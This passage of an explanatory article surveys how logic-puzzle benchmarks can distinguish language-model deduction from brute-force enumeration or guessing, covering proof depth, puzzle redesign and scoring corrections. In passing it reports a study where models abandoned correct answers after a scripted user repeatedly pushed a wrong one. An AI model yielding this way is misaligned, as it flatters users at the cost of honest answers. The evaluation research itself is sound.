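| What does Arnold drink? | Water | 5 | 1 |
| What does Peter drink? | Tea | 2, 5 | 2 |
| Where does Peter live? | House 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
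| Who is the cook? | Arnold | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| What is Peter's hobby? | Gardening | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |

The last answer follows from the first five steps of the deduction given earlier, which use every clue except clue 5. Dropping any of those five clues allows another answer. Without clue 1, for instance, Peter could live in house 2 and be the cook.

Refuting a single wrong answer can take fewer clues than establishing the right one. Four clues are enough to show that Peter is not the cook, and four to show that he is not the photographer, but ruling out both takes five. Yang and colleagues measure only what it takes to refute the answer the user insists on.

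With six clues, a program can find the depth by testing all 64 subsets, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of clues grows. Yang and colleagues' largest puzzles have 32 or 33 clues, and showing that no 15 of 33 clues refute a claim would require testing about a billion subsets.

They use a faster method based on correction sets, which are groups of clues whose removal makes the claim compatible with all the remaining clues. Every refutation must include at least one clue from each correction set, because otherwise it would consist entirely of clues compatible with the claim. The program picks the smallest group of clues that includes one from every correction set found so far, and a solver tests whether that group refutes the claim. If it does, its size is the depth. Otherwise, the program finds a correction set that the group missed and tries again. For Peter's hobby, each of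 clues 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 is a correction set by itself, so the depth must be at least five.

### A matched pair in two sizes

No published study seems to have varied the number of candidates and the proof depth separately and measured how much work solving takes, so the following test is a proposal.

"What does Peter drink?" and "What is Peter's hobby?" make a matched pair. They share a puzzle, a list of clues and 216 candidates, and each question has three possible answers, but the first has a depth of 2 and the second a depth of 5. To change the size, the builder can give each resident a dog, a cat or a fish as a pet, with no two alike, and add the clues that the cook owns the dog and the gardener owns the cat. This raises the number of candidates to 1,296. The depths stay the same because every arrangement of names, drinks and hobbies fits exactly one arrangement of pets, so the new clues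 provide no shortcut to either answer.

The table gives the expected number of tokens, at 40 for each candidate checked or each clue used.

| Question | Candidates | Depth | Enumeration | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's drink, no pets | 216 | 2 | 8,640 | 80 |
| Peter's hobby, no pets | 216 | 5 | 8,640 | 200 |
| Peter's drink, with pets | 1,296 | 2 | 51,840 | 80 |
| Peter's hobby, with pets | 1,296 | 5 | 51,840 | 200 |

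Real token counts will be noisier, but the pattern should still show. Adding pets multiplies an enumerator's work by six and hardly affects a deducer's. Asking about the hobby instead of the drink mainly changes the deducer's work. The token limit should be high enough for an enumerator to finish, or the test will measure only which models run out of tokens. The builder also needs many puzzles, with different names and clues, because token counts vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

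An enumerator might get around this simple version by leaving out the pets, which don't matter. A real test should tie the extra attributes to several others and use a solver to confirm that the depth hasn't changed.

A search with pruning is harder to tell from deduction. For the original puzzle, it needed 24 partial or complete assignments, or 30 if it also tried six arrangements of pets at the end. The builder should therefore also record the pruned size of each puzzle, and include some puzzles where that size grows but the depth doesn't.

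Many models will probably fill in the whole grid whichever question they are asked. The two questions will then take the same amount of work, even if the model deduces every cell. In that case, it is better to vary the depth by changing the clues, as HardcoreLogic did when it loosened them, and to calculate the depth of every cell.

Questions of depth 1 are best left out. Even a committed enumerator will answer "What does Arnold drink?" by reading clue 5.

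Token counts should be compared between puzzles solved by the same model, because models differ in how much they write after reaching an answer. In the tests for *HyperLogic*, two models wrote an average of 6,400 and 6,800 tokens after their first complete answer, about nine times as many as Kimi K3. If the reasoning is visible, it helps to count only the tokens before the first complete answer.

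### What related experiments found

Yang and colleagues come closest to the matched test. They made 12 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair share a grid puzzle and its clues, but one has depth 1 and the other has depth 4, 8, 12 or 16. After the model answered, a scripted user pushed the same wrong answer three times.

With reasoning switched off, all eight models gave in more often on the deep question than on the shallow one, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The number of candidates can't explain this, since it is the same for both. But the experiment measured how often models gave in, not how much work solving took, and every comparison within a puzzle includes a question of depth 1. Across puzzles, the depth of the deep question increases with the size of the grid, from 4 with three houses and three attributes to 16 with seven of each. The rise in concessions from 4 to 16 clues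 could therefore be due to size, depth or both.

The results do rule out full enumeration in one case. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 98.1% of the deep questions correctly before the user applied any pressure. A quarter of those questions are about grids with seven houses and seven attributes, each with about 8 × 10²⁵ candidates.

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, vary size alone. Their tasks, such as planning a delivery route, have many valid solutions, and the model has to find a good one. They prove that if the best solution is spread over $N$ effective possibilities, then

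$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \frac{I + \log 2}{\log N},$$

where $I$ is the information that the search has gained about the best solution. With a million equally likely possibilities, succeeding half the time takes at least 9 bits. A test that splits the possibilities in half yields one bit. Checking a single candidate out of a million yields about 0.00002 bits, which is why brute force scales so badly.

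The bound doesn't directly apply to logic puzzles, because a puzzle's clues already determine its answer. A solver who has read the clues has all the information and only has to compute the answer.

Puzzles solved by a sequence of moves give more evidence that size is a poor guide to difficulty. Utsho and colleagues found that every model failed the hardest water jug problem, in which the solver measures out an amount of water by filling, emptying and pouring between two jugs. Jugs of 7 and 11 litres have at most 96 states, so a model could have listed every state unless the jugs were very large. A Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, yet DeepSeek V3.2 solved one at the highest difficulty level. The prompt listed the moves that had scrambled the cube, so the model could solve it by undoing them in reverse order.

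*NOLLI* (2026), a collection of English and Korean puzzles, shows that puzzle designers can make puzzles harder without making them larger. In 7 of its 15 puzzle types, the harder versions are not consistently larger. Some leave out clues or arrange the constraints differently.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles:

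- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap rows of red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

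On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the models approached that point, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

The most interesting result for detecting brute force is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the search space for the 11-move River Crossing puzzle is far smaller than for the 255-move Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

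Claude had more than enough tokens to solve the smaller puzzle by brute force. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 128 ways. Across these arrangements, there are 864 possible crossings with one or two people aboard, including the forbidden ones. At 40 tokens each, checking them all would take about 35,000 tokens, and Claude had 64,000. It was evidently not carrying out a complete and accurate search.

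In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which is impossible. Lawsen also noted that the Tower of Hanoi needs a very long answer, and that some models stopped early, remarking that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

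The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and the revised paper leaves them out. The objection about length explains less, because by Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help either. Writing the program for 15 disks shows that a model knows the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that it can carry out the method move by move.

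These figures don't fit a constant error rate well, even though a constant rate can produce a sudden collapse. A model that typically goes wrong after 40 moves makes an error on about 2.5% of moves, and at that rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude almost always completed them, so its error rate must have risen with the number of disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more.

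Their River Crossing results are the clearest published case of token use not rising with the number of possible arrangements. Gemini easily solved the puzzles with a two-seat boat, including the 11-move puzzle that Claude had failed to solve. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, a puzzle with about 3 × 10⁶⁰ arrangements. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on the puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat, which has only 2,048 arrangements. That puzzle lacks the simple routine that works for any number of pairs with four seats, in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat.

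So the failures that Shojaee and colleagues observed on solvable puzzles were mostly real, but they were specific to particular models. Utsho and colleagues report that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing at every level they tested. Test builders still can't measure how much reasoning a puzzle takes by counting its states or moves.

### Taking away the room to write

A model that has to answer immediately can't list candidates in its written reasoning. If it still solves a puzzle with thousands of candidates, it is not using written brute force.

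Asking a model for a bare answer doesn't ensure that it will answer without written reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models answered at length a third of the time. The researchers therefore also forced answers by writing the beginning of the reply and cutting the reply off after a few words. The most accurate of the 36 models gained 2.7 points from written reasoning compared with its requested answers, but 16.0 points compared with its forced ones.

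Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't prevent writing either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models with reasoning disabled often quoted the clue that contradicted the user. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so this test is mainly useful for other models.

Models can do a fair amount without writing out their reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling every nine months. If that trend continued, the time would now be about nine minutes.

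Some of this work may involve search that the model doesn't write out. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt put meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer. This raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. The filler contained no reasoning, so the model must have used the extra tokens for computation that it didn't write out.

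Failure under these conditions is hard to interpret, because a ban on writing also hinders deduction. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' internal states as they reasoned in writing. On tasks with several dependent steps, the exact answer could often be read from those states only in the last step or two, which suggests that the models needed the earlier steps to find the answer. A ban may also favour brute force on tiny puzzles. A language model does many calculations in parallel for each token but only a limited number in sequence, so checking eight candidates at once could be easier than following a chain of five deductions.

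### Small changes detect memorization, not brute force

Another common test makes a small change to a puzzle the model has solved and checks whether it can solve the new version. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this into a score for knights and knaves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

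If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.30. A high score suggests that the model remembered answers instead of working them out.

Xie and colleagues changed the puzzles in six ways. Two alter the logic by replacing a whole statement or one part of it so that the solution is different. The other four give the islanders unusual names, rename the two types, reorder the statements, or swap the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

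Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini were trained on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. On the training puzzles with eight islanders, scores reached about 0.5 after some of the changes. Swapping the roles reduced accuracy to almost zero, perhaps because the models kept assuming that knights are honest. But the training generally improved the models' accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of islanders, so they had learned something about solving the puzzles as well as memorizing answers.

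Newer models can still fail tests like this. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that depend on a trick with versions that have no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on the trick riddles but 30.1% on the versions without a trick, where it often invented a clever answer when the plain one was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

The score can't detect brute force, because an enumerator doesn't depend on having seen the puzzle before. After any of the six changes, it still has 256 candidates to check for a puzzle with eight islanders. Suppose an enumerator and a deducer each solve 95% of puzzles, with independent errors. Both will score 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Xie and colleagues interpret a low score combined with high accuracy as a sign of reasoning, so their method would group the enumerator with the deducer.

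A large change in puzzle size is more revealing. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of puzzles with eight islanders and 67% with eighteen. A puzzle with eighteen islanders has 262,144 candidates. Checking them all at 40 tokens each would take over 10 million tokens, so o1 can't have solved these puzzles by writing out every candidate.

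## Designing puzzles that resist brute force

The obvious way to resist brute force is to make puzzles bigger. A puzzle with eighteen islanders, for example, has too many candidate solutions to write out. A designer can also change the clues, the rules or the form of the answer, or mix in puzzles that have no solution.

Much of the evidence on these changes comes from HardcoreLogic, a set of 5,250 altered puzzles from ten games. Liang and colleagues tested 21 models on these and on 1,389 ordinary puzzles from the same games, and every model did worse on the altered ones. They then used a regression to estimate separately how many percentage points each kind of change lowered the open-weight models' accuracy. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance (p above 0.05).

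| Game | More candidates | Looser or more tangled clues | New form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | −74.1 | −2.5* | | |
| Hitori (erase repeated numbers) | −43.5 | | −4.4* | |
| Sudoku | −39.1 | | −23.1 | −14.0 |
| Crypto (decode a text) | −26.6 | | | |
| Kakurasu (mark cells to match sums) | −25.9 | −12.0* | −7.6* | |
| Minesweeper | −25.5 | | −0.1* | −29.6 |
| Logic grids | | −33.6 | | |
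| Navigation (find the shortest route) | | −10.0* | | −5.5* |
| Skyscraper (place buildings by height) | | −2.0* | | −3.7 |
| Tower of Hanoi | | | −22.5 | |

The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably lose less. The three figures in the Sudoku row are also uncertain, because they grow to 53, 52 and 38 points when the regression leaves out puzzles that combine several changes.

### Adding candidates

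Removing a given digit from a Binario grid doubles the number of candidates, and removing one from an ordinary Sudoku multiplies it by nine. In a logic grid, adding a house increases the number far more than adding an attribute does. A grid with four houses and four attributes has 331,776 candidates. A fifth attribute raises that to about 8 million, and a fifth house raises it to about 207 million. After any such change, the builder needs to run a solver to confirm that the puzzle still has only one solution.

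Adding candidates to a puzzle prevents plain enumeration only if it raises their number from below what a model can write out to above it. Of the five games for which Liang and colleagues count candidates, this happens only in Binario. The ordinary Sudokus already had far too many candidates to write out, yet accuracy still fell by 39 points on the altered ones, which have about 10⁵². Blocking enumeration can't explain that drop, because the models couldn't enumerate the ordinary Sudokus either.

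Ordinary Hitori puzzles also keep getting harder with size after there are too many candidates to write out. A 4×4 grid already has 65,536 candidates, and a 5×5 grid has about 34 million. Qwen3-235B solved 88% of the 4×4 grids but only 55% of the 5×5 grids. Since writing out every candidate is impractical at both sizes, the larger grids must be harder for other reasons.

Making a puzzle larger doesn't stop models from attempting brute force. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 40 picture puzzles, a computer to write code on and an hour for each puzzle. In some attempts that ran out of time, the model had found the right method but then tried every combination of unknowns instead of using the puzzle's constraints to rule some out.

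### Loosening the clues

A loose clue rules out fewer candidates, so the solver has to combine more clues to narrow the possibilities by the same amount. In a row of five houses, the dog and the football fan can be placed in 25 ways. "The dog lives immediately to the right of the football fan" allows 4 of them (16%), while "somewhere to the right" allows 10 (40%). Two independent loose clues together allow 40% of 40%, or 16%. The builder can therefore replace one tight clue with two loose ones without changing the number of candidates at the start.

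Loosening clues hinders pruning but not full enumeration, so it is useful only on puzzles that are already too big to enumerate.

The evidence for loosening clues is narrower than for size. The effect is clear only in logic grids, and the estimates for the other four games are all compatible with no effect. Some of the changes made in those four games, such as lengthening the routes in Navigation, were quite different from loosening a clue.

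Loosening clues can also give a puzzle extra solutions. In Skyscraper, the solver fills a grid with building heights, and numbers around the edge show how many buildings are visible from that point. Liang and colleagues hid some of these numbers. On 5×5 grids, where they ensured that only one solution remained, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 24.5%. On 6×6 grids, where they did not ensure this, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 5.0%. They suggest that models guess when a puzzle is too hard to work out, and a guess is more likely to succeed when several answers are right. Extra solutions also shorten enumeration, since a model checks about a quarter of the candidates before finding a solution when there are three, compared with half when there is only one.

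### Changing the rules

A model that has seen thousands of Sudokus may have learned a routine for searching them, and a new rule can make that routine unsuitable. But a new rule doesn't stop plain brute force, which only needs a way to check each candidate solution and can add the rule to that check.

Relabelling the puzzle has little effect. Replacing the digits in Minesweeper with letters lowered the models' scores by 0.1 points, while changing a rule lowered them by 29.6. A number in ordinary Minesweeper gives how many of the surrounding cells contain mines. In the altered version, it gives how many separate clusters those mines form, so three mines touching one another count as one. The altered puzzles have slightly fewer candidates and require fewer choices from a solver, so neither measure explains the drop. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of tracking which mines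 are connected, which is plausible, but the models may also have kept applying the ordinary rule.

For Sudoku, Liang and colleagues used a good method to catch models that ignore a new rule. They added a constraint, such as requiring both diagonals to contain every digit, and chose puzzles that have several solutions under the ordinary rules but only one under the new ones. A model that solves the puzzle in its usual way can follow every ordinary rule and still give a wrong answer.

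Unfamiliar puzzles aren't necessarily hard for current models. In October 2026, Davis, Haller and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on Snowflake Sudoku, in which every puzzle has its own irregular layout of hexagons (*Lattice Deduction Transformers*, 2026). The models solved between 96% and 100% of 50 hard puzzles, using an average of 2,300 to 3,800 tokens. With six possible digits per cell, 20 blank cells would allow 3.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates, so the models were clearly not listing them all. The same models solved only 44% to 68% of a set of very hard Sudokus in the standard layout, and used several times as many tokens.

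Hiding the rule changes what the test measures. The puzzles in Visual Cipher Bench only ask for an answer, and the solver has to work out the method from the drawings. On ten of them, telling three models the main rule raised their average score from 12% to 51%, so most of the difficulty had been in discovering the rule. The logic puzzles in that group were an exception, since the models still solved only 22% of them when told the rule.

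### Asking for an object instead of a number

A model can get a puzzle right by luck if there are only a few possible answers, however many candidates the puzzle has. In *FrontierMath*, vEnhance (2024), a grader at the International Mathematical Olympiad, notes that Olympiad problems with a definite answer usually have one that is "easy to guess but hard to prove". This matters little at the Olympiad, where people grade the proof, but a correct guess gets full credit on a test that marks only the answer.

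A problem from the 2022 Olympiad uses an n×n board containing each number from 1 to n² once. An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells with increasing numbers. The fewest paths a board can have is 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is 25 for a 4×4 board. Someone could guess this formula from a few small boards. Omni-MATH, an earlier benchmark, accepts the formula as the answer. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a 4×4 board with exactly 25 uphill paths. There are about 2 × 10¹³ ways to fill a 4×4 board, and a short program can count the paths in any given board.

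MathConstruct contains 126 competition problems of this kind. Another asks for an n×n matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. (The rank is the number of independent rows.) The idea that solves it is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. Since

$$(i-j)^2 = i^2 - 2ij + j^2,$$

every row is a combination of the same three rows, whatever the size of the matrix. Without that idea, a search for a 10×10 matrix using whole numbers up to 81 would face more than 10¹⁷¹ candidates.

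Balunović and colleagues tested their problems against brute force in two ways. During review, they ran an agent that flagged problems a brute-force program could solve, then revised or dropped those they couldn't otherwise defend. (The designers of the ARC-AGI tests likewise removed tasks that search had solved.) Once the set was finished, they told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write brute-force programs, with two minutes to run and no second attempt. The programs solved 6.3% and 8.1% of the problems, respectively. On inspection, most of the successes involved either luck or some real reasoning.

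The models did better when they could use brute force on small cases and generalise from the results, solving 10.8% and 16.7%. Balunović and colleagues kept the problems solved this way because they considered finding the pattern to be reasoning. vEnhance reports that the organisers of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, strictly rejected problems whose answers a solver could guess from a pattern. The two policies can be reconciled because a guessed number earns credit even if the solver has no idea why it is right, whereas a guessed pattern in MathConstruct has to produce an object that passes the check.

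The builder should repeat such a check with current models, which write much better search programs than those two did. The builder should also consider the size of each problem. Balunović and colleagues tried extreme versions of ten problems, and their brute-force agent solved only the very small versions. For instance, any 2×2 matrix has a rank of at most 3, so the matrix problem is trivial at that size.

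The format has drawbacks. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 problems to find their 126. Complicated answers are also easy to format wrongly, and o3-mini's score rose by 15 points when the software that read its answers could report errors back to it.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems launched in July 2026. Each problem asks for an object that is infeasible to find by brute force, even for a model that can run code, but feasible to check by program. This requirement excludes many important questions and favours fields such as combinatorics and number theory. A program can check whether an object has the right properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution, so a model may fail on a problem because it can't be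 solved.

Builders of logic puzzles can avoid that difficulty, because a solver can check whether a puzzle has a solution. They can ask for the whole grid, as ZebraLogic does, or for part of it if the grid is very long. Even asking only which of five pets lives in each house leaves 120 possible answers. The right answer also shouldn't look more plausible than the wrong ones. Most answers in Visual Cipher Bench are English words or phrases, and Hong and colleagues found cases where a model guessed correctly because a word suited the puzzle's theme.

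### Including puzzles with no solution

If some puzzles have no solution, a model can't assume that one of the candidates must be right. It will be wrong whenever it answers an impossible puzzle with its best guess.

Adding a contradiction is an easy way to make a solvable puzzle impossible. In a Skyscraper puzzle, if someone looking down a column of five buildings sees all five, their heights must rise from 1 to 5, so someone at the other end can see only one. Liang and colleagues changed the clue at that end to a larger number. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a similar method for mazes, placing an obstacle at a junction that every route passes through and then using a search program to confirm that no route remains. For puzzles about combining numbers, it generates random sets and keeps those for which an exhaustive search finds no solution.

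Impossible puzzles don't prevent brute force when there are few candidates, because a model can check them all, as the program does. With three islanders, filling in all eight rows of the truth table either finds a solution or proves that there is none. The only difference is that the model can't stop early, so on average it checks roughly twice as many candidates as it would for a puzzle with one solution.

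When a large puzzle has contradictory clues, showing that it has no solution can be very hard by enumeration but easy by deduction. There are 161,280 ways to fill a 5×5 Skyscraper grid without repeating a height in any row or column. Checking them all would take over 6 million tokens, but if the two clues for one column conflict, comparing them is enough to reject the puzzle.

The main weakness of impossible puzzles is that a model can give the same answer, "unsolvable", whenever it gets stuck. A model that always answered "unsolvable" would score 26% on HardcoreLogic, because that share of its puzzles is impossible. Liang and colleagues looked at correct "unsolvable" answers and found that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B usually gave a real reason, while the weaker MiniMax-M1 more often did not, though the judges who labelled these answers often disagreed. Models also give this answer when every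 problem has a solution. In MathConstruct, 10% of the model QwQ's errors were claims that no solution existed.

A builder can make the answer harder to guess by asking which three clues conflict. A puzzle with 12 clues has 220 possible sets of three, and a solver can check whether the chosen set is contradictory. If the puzzle is small, a model can still find such a set by enumeration. It would have to record which clues each candidate solution breaks, then look for three clues such that every candidate breaks at least one of them.

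### When a bigger puzzle tests bookkeeping

The main objection to most of these changes is that a longer puzzle gives a model more to keep track of. The model may fail because it loses its place or runs out of tokens, even if it could make every deduction.

Davis and colleagues gave three models mazes on a 30×30 grid and asked them to return the whole grid with the shortest path marked. Each model returned between 16 and 18 malformed grids out of 50, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. On the hard Sudokus, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 23 of 50, and in 14 of those it reached the 100,000-token limit.

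*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case with Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps in a grid. Kimi K2 Thinking solved all 15 puzzles at the three easier levels, averaging about 32,000 tokens at the third level. At the hardest level it solved none of five and averaged 65,536 tokens, which is 2¹⁶ and almost certainly the token limit. The hardest puzzles took more than twice as many tokens as those at the third level, but the results don't show whether the model would have solved them with a higher limit.

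How researchers score unfinished replies can change the conclusion. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum reasoning effort, replies on 14 items exceeded 64,000 tokens, mostly for the largest puzzles and systems of equations. Yang and colleagues treated these replies as missing, whereas Liang and colleagues counted unfinished reasoning as wrong. Treating the replies as missing leaves out some of the hardest cases, while counting them as wrong mixes failures caused by length with failures of deduction.

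Puzzle designers can make brute force harder by adding candidate solutions while keeping the shortest proof short. Adding pets to the puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold did this. The answer should also stay short enough for a model to copy out reliably.

A useful addition is a control puzzle of the same size and answer format whose clues give the facts almost directly. If a model fails the control, its failures on the real puzzles are weak evidence about its ability to deduce.

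### One small puzzle, redesigned

Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee are knights or knaves, and an odd number of them are knights. They make these statements:

- Ann: "Cal and Dee are of different types."
- Ben: "Dee and Ann are of the same type."
- Cal: "Ann and Ben are of different types."
- Dee: "Ben and Cal are of different types."

Is Cal a knight? There are 16 candidates and two possible answers, so a model can easily enumerate the candidates or just guess. Deduction takes two steps:

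1. Ben says that Dee and Ann match, which means that an even number of them are knights. If he is a knight, this is true, and counting him makes the number odd. If he is a knave, the number is already odd, and counting him adds no knight. Either way, Ann, Ben and Dee include an odd number of knights.
2. The whole group also has an odd number, so Cal is a knave.

Now suppose there are 20 islanders in a circle, numbered 1 to 20, and again an odd number are knights. Each makes a statement about the 18 islanders other than the speaker and the next islander in the circle. Islanders 3, 4, 8, 13, 15, 16 and 20 say that an even number of these 18 are knights, and the rest say that an odd number are. Which of islanders 1 to 10 are knights?

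The same two steps work for each islander. Anyone whose predecessor said "even" is a knave, and anyone whose predecessor said "odd" is a knight. The knights among the first ten are therefore 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (S) | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 1,024 |
| Clues needed to settle one islander | 2 | 2 |
| Deductive steps | 2 | 20 |
| Assignments considered by a search with pruning | 22 | 1,572,862 |
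| Tokens to enumerate, at 40 per candidate | 640 | 42 million |
| Tokens to deduce, at 40 per step | 80 | 800 |

Pruning doesn't help because every statement concerns nearly everyone, so a search can't test any statement until it has assigned values to 19 islanders. On the earlier island of twenty, a search with pruning needed only 44 assignments.

The redesign works only if the model can't run code. A model that guessed the link between "odd" and "knight" would be right half the time, despite the 1,024 possible answers. The builder would need to vary whether the total is odd or even, and to change the form of the statements before models learn the trick.

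Removing the opening clue, that an odd number of islanders are knights, makes the puzzle harder. There are still 1,048,576 candidates and the same single solution, but determining any one islander's type now takes 19 statements instead of two clues. A model that solves the first version but fails the second can evidently keep track of twenty islanders, so the longer proof is the more likely reason it fails.

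## Scoring that gives less credit for guessing and brute force

Benchmark designers who can't redesign a puzzle can still change how much credit a correct answer gets. Most alternative scoring rules target guessing, which is easier to correct for than brute force. Guesses are usually wrong, and the rate of lucky ones is easy to calculate, but a model that finishes an exhaustive search will have the correct answer.

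### Taking luck out of a score

If a puzzle has S candidate solutions and the solver must give the whole solution, a random guess is right with probability 1/S, which is the chance level, c. If the solver only has to give one detail, c is 1 divided by the number of possible answers, so it is 1/5 for naming which of five people owns the zebra.

Suppose a model works out a share r of the puzzles and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then p = r + (1 − r)c, and solving for r gives the usual correction for chance:

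$$r = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

Mondorf and Plank tested models on puzzles with three islanders, where c is 1/8, and the models scored between 7% and 32%. The correction lowers the best score to 22% and the worst to −6%, so the worst model did slightly worse than guessing. With 216 candidates, the correction only lowers a score of 90% to 89.95%. A test that mixes puzzle sizes should correct each puzzle separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, does this because its questions have different numbers of options.

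The true chance level is often higher than 1/S. A model that uses one clue to discard half the candidates doubles its chance of guessing correctly. Lopsided answers also raise the chance level. If 95% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 95%. The correction then divides by 0.05, which magnifies small errors. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of AI agents working in different languages, includes a case with a chance level of 0.947. An error of 0.005 in that figure would move the corrected score from +0.046 to −0.055.

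None of this affects brute force. An enumerator that solves every puzzle scores 100% before the correction and 100% after it.

### Many attempts at the same puzzle

Luck matters much more when a model gets several attempts and one success is enough, as in pass@k. The chance that at least one of k independent random guesses is right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k.$$

| Candidates (S) | Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one lucky answer |
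|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 90% |
| 216 | 128 | 45% |
| 1,296 | 128 | 9% |

A guesser that never repeats an answer has an even higher chance of success, k/S, which is 59% for the middle row. With four candidates, it is certain to succeed. Such a guesser is using brute force and relying on the grader to check its answers, which is why GPT-4o's pass@128 on ZebraLogic overstated what the model could do alone.

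Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had models answer each question eight times. On a science test with four options, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning switched on and 65% with it off. Wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time. The formula is therefore a useful warning, but a builder can't subtract its result from a measured pass@k.

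With enough attempts, pass@k approaches 100% on any problem that the model has some chance of getting right. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every one at least once.

They suggest reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. For 128 attempts, the average τ under these weights is 1/129, so pass@128 mostly measures whether a model succeeds about 1% of the time. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the untrained model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least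 four fifths. The best of the trained versions solved 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

The threshold for counting a question as solved has to be well above chance. A guesser facing four options is right a quarter of the time, so a threshold of one fifth would count most of the test as solved. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on reasoning about medical records, counts a question as solved only if the model gives the right answer significantly more often than it would by guessing. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, also reports the share of tasks solved on every attempt. With four options and three attempts, a guesser would be right every time on one question in 64.

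Another remedy is not to use pass@k on multiple-choice tests. *MaP* (2025), a paper on measuring a model's progress during training, does this because guessing adds noise when there are few possible answers. On one multiple-choice test, the rank correlation between score and training progress fell from 0.50 with one attempt to 0.30 with four. On mathematics and coding problems, where lucky guesses are rare, extra attempts made the scores track progress more closely.

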